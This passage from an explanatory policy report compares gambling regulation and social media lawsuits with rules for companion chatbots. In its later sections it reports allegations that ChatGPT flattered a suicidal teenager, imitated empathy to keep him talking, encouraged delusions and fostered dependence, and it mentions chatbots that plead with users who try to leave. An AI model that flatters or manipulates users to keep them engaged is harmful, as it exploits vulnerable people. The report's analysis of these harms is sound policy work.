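Britain is also regulating the design of betting machines. From June 2027, new machines of the main high-stakes types must have time and loss limits and show players how much they have won or lost overall. They can't have turbo or "slam-stop" features, which speed up a spin or let players feel that they control where it stops. Existing machines are exempt (Tupikova, 2026, *Gambling Commission Sets Limits for New Gaming Machines From June 2027*). A chatbot regulator would have little reason to grant such an exemption, since a company can update a hosted chatbot for everyone at once.

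### Tools that rely on the player

Most gambling companies let customers limit their own deposits, but few customers do. *Gambling Policy and Research Unit Synthesis report* (Collerton, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 8% use such tools. The University of Sydney's *Voluntary betting controls are a bad gamble* (2021) reports that 83% of 39,853 Australian betting accounts used none of the tools studied. Design is part of the reason, as many websites hide the tools in menus and suggest high limits. Replacing the suggestions with an empty box reduced the average limit people set by 45%.

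Heirene and Gainsbury (2021) found in *Encouraging and evaluating limit-setting among on-line gamblers* that people who set limits lost less afterwards. The experiment randomly assigned customers to receive messages about limits, which led slightly more people to set one. But customers chose whether to set a limit, and those who did may already have been planning to cut down.

The table gives results from experiments with messages and information. The first two come from Collerton and colleagues, the third from the Behavioural Insights Team's *Financial institutions as harm reducers* (2026), and the last two from a Norwegian trial described in *Reaching Out to Big Losers*.

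| What people received | Result |
|---|---|
| Monthly statements of their gambling | Bets 2% to 7% lower in a simulated game, depending on the design |
| Odds stated as "lose £7 for every £100 bet" | 68% chose to play a slot game, compared with 75% |
| Messages in a banking app | No statistically significant change |
| A letter from the gambling company | Expected losses fell 13% over a year, compared with 7% without contact |
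| A phone call from the gambling company | Expected losses fell 30% over a year, compared with 7% without contact |

The phone call stands out, although its figure covers only the 596 people per group for whom the trial went to plan, out of 1,003 assigned to each. Staff called heavy gamblers, encouraged them to think about their habits and helped them take action if they wanted to. The break reminders in Californian and Chinese chatbot law are much closer to the banking messages than to these calls. A conversation with a trained person might do more for the heaviest users, but many chatbot companies don't have their users' phone numbers, and a call about someone's private conversations could feel intrusive.

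#### Self-exclusion

In Britain, people who want to stop gambling can exclude themselves by registering once with GamStop, a scheme that blocks them from every licensed gambling website for up to five years. This helps someone who can resist gambling today but doubts they will be able to next week. Betting shops run separate schemes, which depend on staff recognising the person.

Even the online scheme has gaps. After a gambling-related death, a coroner asked the Gambling Commission to bring National Lottery draws into GamStop, according to *Coroner Urges National Lottery To Join GAMSTOP* (2026). Illegal websites ignore the scheme, and *Gambling Commission* (2026), a news report on the regulator's research, lists searches for sites outside GamStop and wariness of data checks among the routes to illegal gambling. *UKGC Study* (2026) reports that among people who repeatedly paid illegal sites,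 91% also used licensed ones and 45% scored at least eight on a standard questionnaire, the threshold for problem gambling.

A similar register for companion chatbots would give adults a way to block all of them at once. It would suit the user quoted by Poonsiriwong and colleagues who couldn't stop reviving a lost companion. It would be less reliable than GamStop, because licensed gambling sites must verify every customer's identity, while many chatbots let people sign up with an email address. Requiring everyone to prove who they are would heavily burden users who have no problem. A phone or app store could instead apply the block on the user's own device.

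### Norway's binding limits

Norway sets a loss limit that players can't raise. At Norsk Tipping, the state-owned company that offers most legal gambling there, customers can lose at most 20,000 kroner (about €1,700) a month across all games, according to *Concentration of gambling spending by product type*. Customers aged 18 to 20 can lose only 2,000. Customers must identify themselves for every game except paper scratch cards, so they can't escape the limit by switching from slots to bingo, as British players could when they moved from roulette to slots.

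Most customers seem to accept the deposit limit. *Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data* describes a survey of 2,352 online gamblers. Four-fifths had a positive view of the limit, and very few played with other companies after reaching it. But the sample probably missed people who had already left for foreign websites.

The limit's effect is hard to isolate because Norway changed several rules over the same years. There is better evidence about a more drastic measure, Norway's removal of slot machines from public places in 2007. Norway then replaced them with fewer, less harmful machines. Gambling and the need for treatment both fell, according to *Addressing gambling harms by reducing the supply of electronic gambling machines*. Internet gambling did not fall, and patients at treatment centres bet online more (*Using the Synthetic Control Method*).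 Finland later combined restrictions on machines with compulsory limits, and *Availability restrictions and mandatory precommitment in land-based gambling* found that online play didn't fully make up for the drop in spending. That study had no data from foreign gambling sites, so it may understate how much people switched to online play.

Together with the British terminals, this evidence suggests that binding rules reduce gambling more than optional tools do, though some people will gamble elsewhere. For chatbots, it supports fixed protections over settings that users must find and turn on. It doesn't show how strict a limit should be. A monthly loss of 20,000 kroner could ruin a low-paid worker but go unnoticed by a millionaire, so *One size does not fit all* proposes limits based on income. Nobody knows what measure could replace income in setting limits for chatbot users.

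Norway's limit also works because one company runs most of the market. *Limit-setting in online gambling* found system-wide limits in only three European countries: Norway, Finland and Germany. Norway and Finland relied on state monopolies. Germany has many private companies, so it runs a central database that adds up each person's deposits across them. Adam's Law has no such database, so its two-hour limit starts again when a teenager opens another company's chatbot.

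### Belgium's loot-box ban

A loot box gives a video game player a random reward, often for money. In 2018 the Belgian Gaming Commission decided that paid loot boxes were gambling under existing law and threatened to prosecute companies that kept selling them. Some large publishers withdrew theirs.

In mid-2022 the researcher Leon Xiao checked the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium and found that 82 still sold loot boxes for real money (Xiao, 2023, *The Belgian 'ban' on loot boxes did NOT work*). An earlier survey cited by Xiao et al. had found loot boxes in 59% of top games in the UK, which had no ban. The surveys differ in date and method, so the higher Belgian figure doesn't show that the ban made things worse, but there is no sign that it worked. Xiao could also open some of the UK's loot boxes from Belgium, according to *Loot boxes remain prevalent in Belgium despite their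 "ban"*. Belgium's justice minister accepted the findings.

Losses on the betting terminals' high-stakes games fell by 99% within a year because every bookmaker needs a licence, has premises that inspectors can visit and could lose its whole business. Belgium's regulator, by contrast, had no licence to take away from game companies, many of them abroad, and too little money to prosecute them.

Chatbot companies are more like the game companies. A ban on companions for minors, such as the one in the GUARD Act, might therefore remove the best-known apps and leave hundreds of obscure ones. To avoid this, legislators could require companies to register companion chatbots before app stores list them. They could also fund regular checks like Xiao's. Checking a chatbot takes longer than checking a game, because a loot box usually has a button and a price, while a companion's declarations of love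 may not appear until the third week of use.

### Responsible gambling and who pays for research

Many of the optional tools reflect an approach called responsible gambling. Its best-known statement is the Reno model, which the psychologists Blaszczynski, Ladouceur and Shaffer published in 2004. They argued that companies and governments should provide information and help, but that the decision to gamble belongs to the individual. They also valued gambling as recreation, which most people enjoy without serious harm.

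Critics who favour a public health approach reply that addiction weakens people's ability to make that decision, and that companies profit from this. Xiao et al. cite an analysis in which the top 1% of loot-box buyers generated 26% of the revenue. Information often fails to help even people without a gambling problem. In one trial that Collerton and colleagues describe, participants took a "93% return to player" to mean that they would win 93 times out of 100. The same doubt applies to laws that mainly require chatbots to disclose that they aren't human.

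The dispute extends to research, much of which gambling companies have funded. In Britain they long made voluntary donations, chiefly to the charity GambleAware, which commissioned studies and treatment. Critics argued that this encouraged research on the psychology of problem gamblers instead of on the products, and that researchers who depended on the money would avoid awkward questions. Defenders replied that companies have the data and the customers, and that a well-designed study is informative whoever pays for it. The Norwegian trial of phone calls supports the defenders, since it needed Norsk Tipping's cooperation and its random assignment makes the result credible. But the critics also have a point, because random assignment doesn't affect which questions get funded.

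Since 6 April 2025, British gambling companies have had to pay a levy to the Gambling Commission, as the law firm Harris Hagan explains. Online companies pay 1.1% of their yield and betting shops 0.5%. The government expected this to raise about £100 million a year, half for treatment, 30% for prevention and 20% for research. Companies no longer choose how much to give or who receives it.

A levy on chatbot companies could pay for independent trials of their products, whose effects researchers now often study with the companies' help. OpenAI staff, for example, worked on the 2025 studies of heavy ChatGPT use. But it is less obvious what to tax than it is with gambling. Nearly all of a bookmaker's revenue comes from gambling, whereas OpenAI also earns money from programmers and businesses, and many people who confide in ChatGPT pay nothing. A charge based on hours of personal conversation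 would be fairer, though the company would have to classify everyone's chats to calculate it.

Researchers also need access to data, which money alone doesn't give them. Collerton and colleagues want the law to make gambling companies contribute data to a central database, so that researchers don't have to negotiate with each company. Legislators regulating chatbots should copy that requirement too, with stricter privacy rules.

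## What social media regulation shows

Unlike gambling companies in Britain, which need a licence before they take bets, social media companies needed no permission to launch. Facebook had about 2.9 billion monthly users by 2021, when the public first saw much of what its own researchers had found about teenagers. Governments, scientists and courts have since argued about harm from products that most people already use.

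### What the companies' researchers found

In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* published documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had copied before leaving. According to one slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. The figure came from a survey and described only girls who already felt bad about their bodies. Facebook replied that for 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, all but body image, more of the girls who had the problem felt that Instagram helped than that it hurt.

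Asking people whether an app makes them feel worse is a poor way to establish cause, but Facebook also ran an experiment. According to court filings that became public in November 2025, people who stopped using Facebook for a week in 2020 reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The company ended the project and later said the method was flawed because participants who expected to feel better might report that they did. This is a real weakness of most studies in which people give up social media, but outside researchers couldn't judge it because the company hadn't published the study.

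### The scientific dispute

The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jean Twenge argue that smartphones and social media are a major cause of the decline in teenagers' mental health. In US government surveys, the share of girls aged 12 to 17 with a major depressive episode in the past year rose from about 12% in 2010 to 29% in 2021. Many teenagers got smartphones during the same period, and Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation* (2024) persuaded many legislators that the two trends were connected.

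Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski had published the best-known evidence on the other side in 2019. They analysed surveys of 355,358 teenagers and found that the use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. Regularly eating potatoes had almost as negative an association with well-being, and wearing glasses had a more negative one. Candice Odgers, another psychologist, reviewed Haidt's book for *Nature* and argued that hundreds of studies had found no association, a small one or mixed results. She added that distress may lead young people to use social media more, rather than social media use causing the distress.

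Haidt and Twenge replied that the 0.4% figure combined social media with television and other screens, and girls with boys. For girls and social media alone, they put the correlation with poor mental health at about 0.15 to 0.20. The share of variation explained is the square of the correlation, so 0.4% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, roughly a third of their estimate. If 20% of a group of girls are depressed and half of the group are heavy users, a correlation of 0.06 would mean that about 22% of the heavy users and 18% of the light users are depressed. A correlation of 0.20 would mean 28% and 12%, a difference that would matter a great deal if social media were the cause.

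Experiments and natural experiments are more informative about cause, and they have found small average effects. In one large study, adults who left Facebook for the six weeks before the 2020 US election scored 0.06 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who left for only the first week. The difference for Instagram was 0.04. Braghieri and colleagues compared American colleges that got Facebook at different times between 2004 and 2006, and found that its arrival worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. None of these studies covers 13-year-olds, or the effects of growing up among classmates who all use Instagram.

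### Average effects and vulnerable users

Much of the dispute came from confusing social media's average effect with its effect on the people it harms most. A small average effect could mean that social media barely affects anyone, or that it badly affects a few people. If one teenager in ten loses half a standard deviation of well-being and the other nine lose nothing, the average loss is 0.05 standard deviations, about the size of the effects in the experiments on leaving Facebook and Instagram. It was therefore a mistake to cite the average to show that social media was safe, or to treat a few tragic cases, or the slide about girls who already disliked their bodies, as evidence about teenagers in general.

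In a 2020 study, Beyens and colleagues asked 63 Dutch teenagers several times a day how they felt. After browsing social media, 46% tended to feel better, 44% felt no different and 10% felt worse. The sample was tiny and the feelings were momentary, but the results suggest that an average can hide opposite effects. Orben, Przybylski and colleagues later found that higher use predicted lower life satisfaction after a year at some ages, including 11 to 13 for girls, but not at others.

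Chatbot researchers could make the same mistake. Kirk and colleagues found that relationship-seeking chatbots had no average effect on mental health after four weeks, which is compatible with serious harm to a few participants. But a small average effect isn't evidence that a few people were seriously harmed, which someone would have to show by identifying the group and demonstrating that the product harmed its members.

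### Suing over design instead of content

For years, American families could rarely get such a claim before a jury. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally protects online companies from liability for what their users post. The First Amendment protects much of the same material. If a girl developed an eating disorder after seeing thousands of posts about dieting, the company could answer that other people had written them.

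Lawyers got around this by treating the app as a defective product. In 2021, a federal appeals court set an important precedent by letting parents sue Snapchat over a filter that displayed the user's speed. Their sons had died in a high-speed crash shortly after one of them opened the filter. Section 230 didn't apply because the claim concerned a tool the company had built. Later plaintiffs made the same argument about endless feeds, autoplaying videos, notifications and beauty filters.

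The companies object that these features can't be separated from the content they deliver, since an endless feed of dull material wouldn't keep a child awake. The objection is strong because a jury has to imagine how the same design would have affected the plaintiff without considering what the plaintiff saw. But a notification at 3 a.m. can wake a child whatever it contains, so the theory works better for some features than for others.

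### The K.G.M. trial

K.G.M., the young woman mentioned earlier, brought the first social media addiction case to reach a verdict. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) describes five weeks of testimony. K.G.M., then 20, said she started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11, and hid in the school bathroom to check how many likes her posts had. She developed depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance.

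The plaintiff's lawyers relied heavily on Meta's internal documents. According to one, the company had to bring users in as "tweens" to "win big with teens". Another showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13. The defence pointed to records of emotional and physical abuse at home, and said her therapist had never noted that social media contributed to her problems.

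The jurors had to decide whether the apps had been a "substantial factor" in her illness, not whether they were the only cause or even the main one. The jury deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026). On 25 March 2026 it found Meta and Google negligent, in part for failing to warn users of the dangers, and awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share was $4.2 million and Google's $1.8 million, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *Meta, Google lose California case over social media harm to kids* (2026). Snap and TikTok had settled before the trial.

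On 9 June Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that she rejected the Section 230 defence because the law doesn't address design choices and she had repeatedly told the jury to disregard content. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* reports that she also rejected the First Amendment defence. By July both companies were challenging the verdict again (So, 2026, *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict*), and Meta's appeal was still pending in November.

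The documents are good evidence that Meta wanted young users and knew it had them, but much weaker evidence that Instagram made K.G.M. ill. A jury can reasonably find that a product was a substantial factor in one person's illness, but its verdict doesn't establish how many other people the product harms.

### Other trials and settlements

The table gives the main results of 2026.

| Date | Parties | Result |
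|---|---|---|
| 24 March | New Mexico and Meta | Jury orders $375 million for misleading consumers about safety |
| 25 March | K.G.M., Meta and Google | Jury awards $6 million |
| July | A second individual plaintiff and four companies | TikTok, YouTube and Snap settle, and the plaintiff drops the case against Meta |
| 6 August | New Mexico and Meta | Judge orders a further $567 million and new safeguards |
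| 26 August | 52 attorneys general and Meta | Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion and change its apps |
| September | Alabama and TikTok | TikTok agrees to pay at least $100 million |
| October and November | Two teenagers and four companies | All four companies settle on confidential terms |

In New Mexico, a judge ruled that harm to children from Meta's platforms was a public nuisance, comparing the platforms to factories and the harm to pollution. ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reports that he ordered warnings, restrictions on Meta's chatbots, and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, or about three hours a day. He did not restrict endless scrolling or autoplay, reasoning that Meta's competitors use them too and that doing so would put Meta at a disadvantage. Meta said it would appeal. The two penalties total $942 million, against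 a 2025 profit of about $60 billion (KRWG's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026)), or roughly six days' profit.

The August settlement is much larger. It guarantees the states $12 billion, but Meta owes most of the rest only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar obligations (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026). This condition is meant to address the New Mexico judge's concern that a company loses users if it alone becomes less absorbing. Teenagers get a default limit of two hours a day, restrictions at night, hidden like counts and the choice of a feed that isn't personalised, according to ABC7 New York's *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026). This settlement also leaves endless scrolling in place. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. New Mexico and Florida did not join the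 settlement, and it doesn't end the suits by individuals and school districts (Ortutay, Chan and Huamani, *META REACHES $18B SETTLEMENT WITH STATES*).

The individual trials were supposed to show what thousands of similar claims were worth. But Bansal (2026) points out in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* that most of the test cases have settled, which sets no precedent and gives the remaining parties little information. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor, told Bansal that the companies have decent defences on causation but expect juries to dislike them. If so, the settlements are better evidence of how companies see juries than of how social media affects teenagers.

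### Laws on addictive feeds

State legislators also turned from regulating content to regulating design, with mixed results in court. A 2024 California law bars companies from showing minors an "addictive feed", meaning one personalised from their data, without a parent's consent. In September 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block those limits because the trade group suing lacked standing to challenge them. The court applied intermediate scrutiny to a requirement that minors' accounts be private by default, and upheld it. But it applied strict scrutiny to a rule that hid like counts from minors, and blocked it.

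In February 2026 a federal judge ruled against a Virginia law that limited under-16s to an hour of social media a day unless a parent agreed. She found that the law covered both too much and too little, and would fail even intermediate scrutiny. On 14 October an appeals court upheld a Florida law that keeps younger teenagers off platforms with addictive features. It is hard to draw a rule from these two decisions, but courts seem more willing to accept restrictions on how a platform works than on what it displays or how long people may read it.

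Settlements can go further than laws, because a company can agree to rules that a legislature may be unable to impose. Meta accepted a daily time limit and hidden like counts, the kinds of rules that courts had blocked in Virginia and California. Adam's Law doesn't rest on such an agreement, so its time limits for chatbots may face the same challenge as Virginia's.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a platform's choices about which posts to display can be protected speech, but it left open whether this covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no content standards. A chatbot that infers what its user wants to hear and provides it may be closer to such a feed than to a newspaper editor.

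#### California's AB 1709

California went further with AB 1709, which Newsom signed on the same day as Adam's Law. Lecher describes it as barring teenagers from "addictive" social media. It applies to under-16s and targets features such as autoplay and endless scrolling. Unlike Australia's ban on accounts, defining the restricted product by its features gives companies a reason to offer teenagers a version without those features.

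The Electronic Frontier Foundation objects that a state can't keep under-16s away from part of the internet without checking everyone's age, which threatens adults' privacy and anonymity. It also argues that young people have their own right to speak and read online, and that these restrictions can cut off those who have no support at home. The first objection would be weaker if platforms relied on the age signal that California will require operating systems to send from 2027. The second is harder to answer with technology, because a 15-year-old who follows the news on a personalised feed would still lose that feed, even though nobody has shown that it harms them.

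### The same arguments about chatbots

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their son Adam's death. *Raine v. OpenAI* closely follows the design theory. The Raines claim that ChatGPT was defective because it flattered Adam, remembered what he confided and imitated human empathy to keep him talking, and that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's safety testing. They also allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but no safeguard ended the conversations.

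OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer that November. It argued that Adam had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he broke OpenAI's terms by using it without a parent's permission and getting around its safeguards. The argument about his earlier suicidal thoughts resembles Meta's argument about K.G.M.'s home life. The argument about terms is a weak defence of the design, since a company that offers a product to teenagers should expect some of them to break its terms. The case doesn't appear to have reached a verdict.

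Section 230 is less of an obstacle for the Raines than it was for K.G.M., because it protects companies from liability for information that somebody else provides, and a chatbot's replies come from the company's own model. Two of the politicians who wrote Section 230 said in 2023 that they didn't think it covered generative AI. The First Amendment is more of an obstacle for the Raines than it was for K.G.M. A jury can at least try to consider a notification apart from the post it announces, but when a chatbot tells a lonely boy that it understands him better than his family does, the design and the words are the same thing. The judge in *Garcia* avoided the First Amendment question, and a higher court will have to answer it eventually.

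#### The state suits

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. The states coordinated the suits and share outside lawyers. The states' main claim, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were not, particularly in what it told parents. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They cite its sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI sought to make users dependent, and they accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent.

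This approach succeeded against Meta in New Mexico. It has an advantage over a wrongful death suit, because a state that alleges deception can focus on what the company knew and what it told the public, without proving that the product caused a particular person's death. OpenAI has published estimates of how many users show signs of crisis, which may help the states show what it knew, or help OpenAI show that it was open about the problem.

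OpenAI responded that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that the company had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls, in August. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and the coalition is far smaller than the group of 42 that sued Meta in 2023. Florida had sued OpenAI in June, so nine state courts will consider similar claims and may reach different answers. The suits are at an early stage. Lawyers filed four more private suits in California on the day the eight states sued, and many of the private suits there are proceeding together before one court.

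### Lessons for chatbot regulators

Facebook's experiment on quitting remained private for five years and became public only because of a lawsuit. Regulators should therefore secure access to chatbot companies' data from the start. Lawsuits are an unreliable substitute because a settlement usually ends the disclosure of documents. The auditor in Meta's settlement can examine raw data and internal documents, but Bansal and Hendrix quote a former Meta researcher's concern that the states will have to keep the auditor's reports confidential. A chatbot law should require such reports to be published, with users' personal details removed.

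A sceptic could reply that the leaked slides made policy worse, because legislators treated a survey of girls who already disliked their bodies as proof that Instagram was harming a third of all girls, and acted before anyone had established the cause. That is a reason for regulators to demand the underlying data and the results of randomised tests instead of summaries. This evidence would also help a company that had done no harm.

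The court decisions also favour rules about design. Bernstein, in *We Are Rushing Into the Same Mistakes We Made With Social Media*, recommends adapting the laws on addictive features to chatbots, for example by limiting notifications, excessive praise and declarations of attachment. But there is little evidence that any single feature of social media causes mental illness, because most experiments remove the whole app. Facebook had no endless feed when it reached the colleges that Braghieri and colleagues studied, and the students' mental health still got worse. A legislature that bans endless scrolling may be choosing that feature because it is easy to describe rather than because it is harmful. Chatbot regulators are in a better position, because researchers have tested flattery and manipulative farewells separately, though so far only for short-term effects.

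Companies will probably spend years challenging whatever regulators choose. K.G.M. sued in July 2023, won in March 2026 and is still waiting for the appeal. Chatbot companies may replace a model several times in that period, so a law should let a regulator update its list of restricted behaviours and let a court strike out one part of the law while keeping the rest. Legal challenges can also help users. Virginia's time limit failed because the state hadn't fitted the rule to the harm, and a court that stops such a rule protects teenagers who were using the product without trouble.

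The last lesson is the most disputed. Bernstein argues that a new technology is easy to change for only a short time, before businesses depend on it and people build their lives around it, and that regulators missed this window with social media. The philosopher of technology David Collingridge observed in 1980 that people learn a technology's effects only once it has become hard to change. Bernstein accepts that acting early may deprive society of benefits that nobody has discovered yet. The window for companion chatbots may already be closing. Bernstein describes them as not yet mainstream among young people, but cites a survey in which 52% of teenagers used them regularly.

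Odgers and other sceptics would question whether waiting was the mistake. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences concluded that the research didn't show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. If that is right, governments were about to restrict teenagers' speech and check adults' ages for little benefit, and the attention could have gone to better-established causes of distress, such as poverty and a shortage of therapists. Three months after Australia's ban began, most children there reported little or no change in their well-being, although the platforms had barely enforced the ban.

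Each side's argument applies more strongly to some rules than to others. Requiring companies to share data, or to stop their chatbots from pleading with users who want to leave, would hardly burden users if the danger turns out to be small, so legislators can reasonably do both now. Excluding all teenagers from companion chatbots could leave some of them much worse off, so a legislature that does it should set an expiry date and pay for a study with a proper comparison group before the law takes effect.
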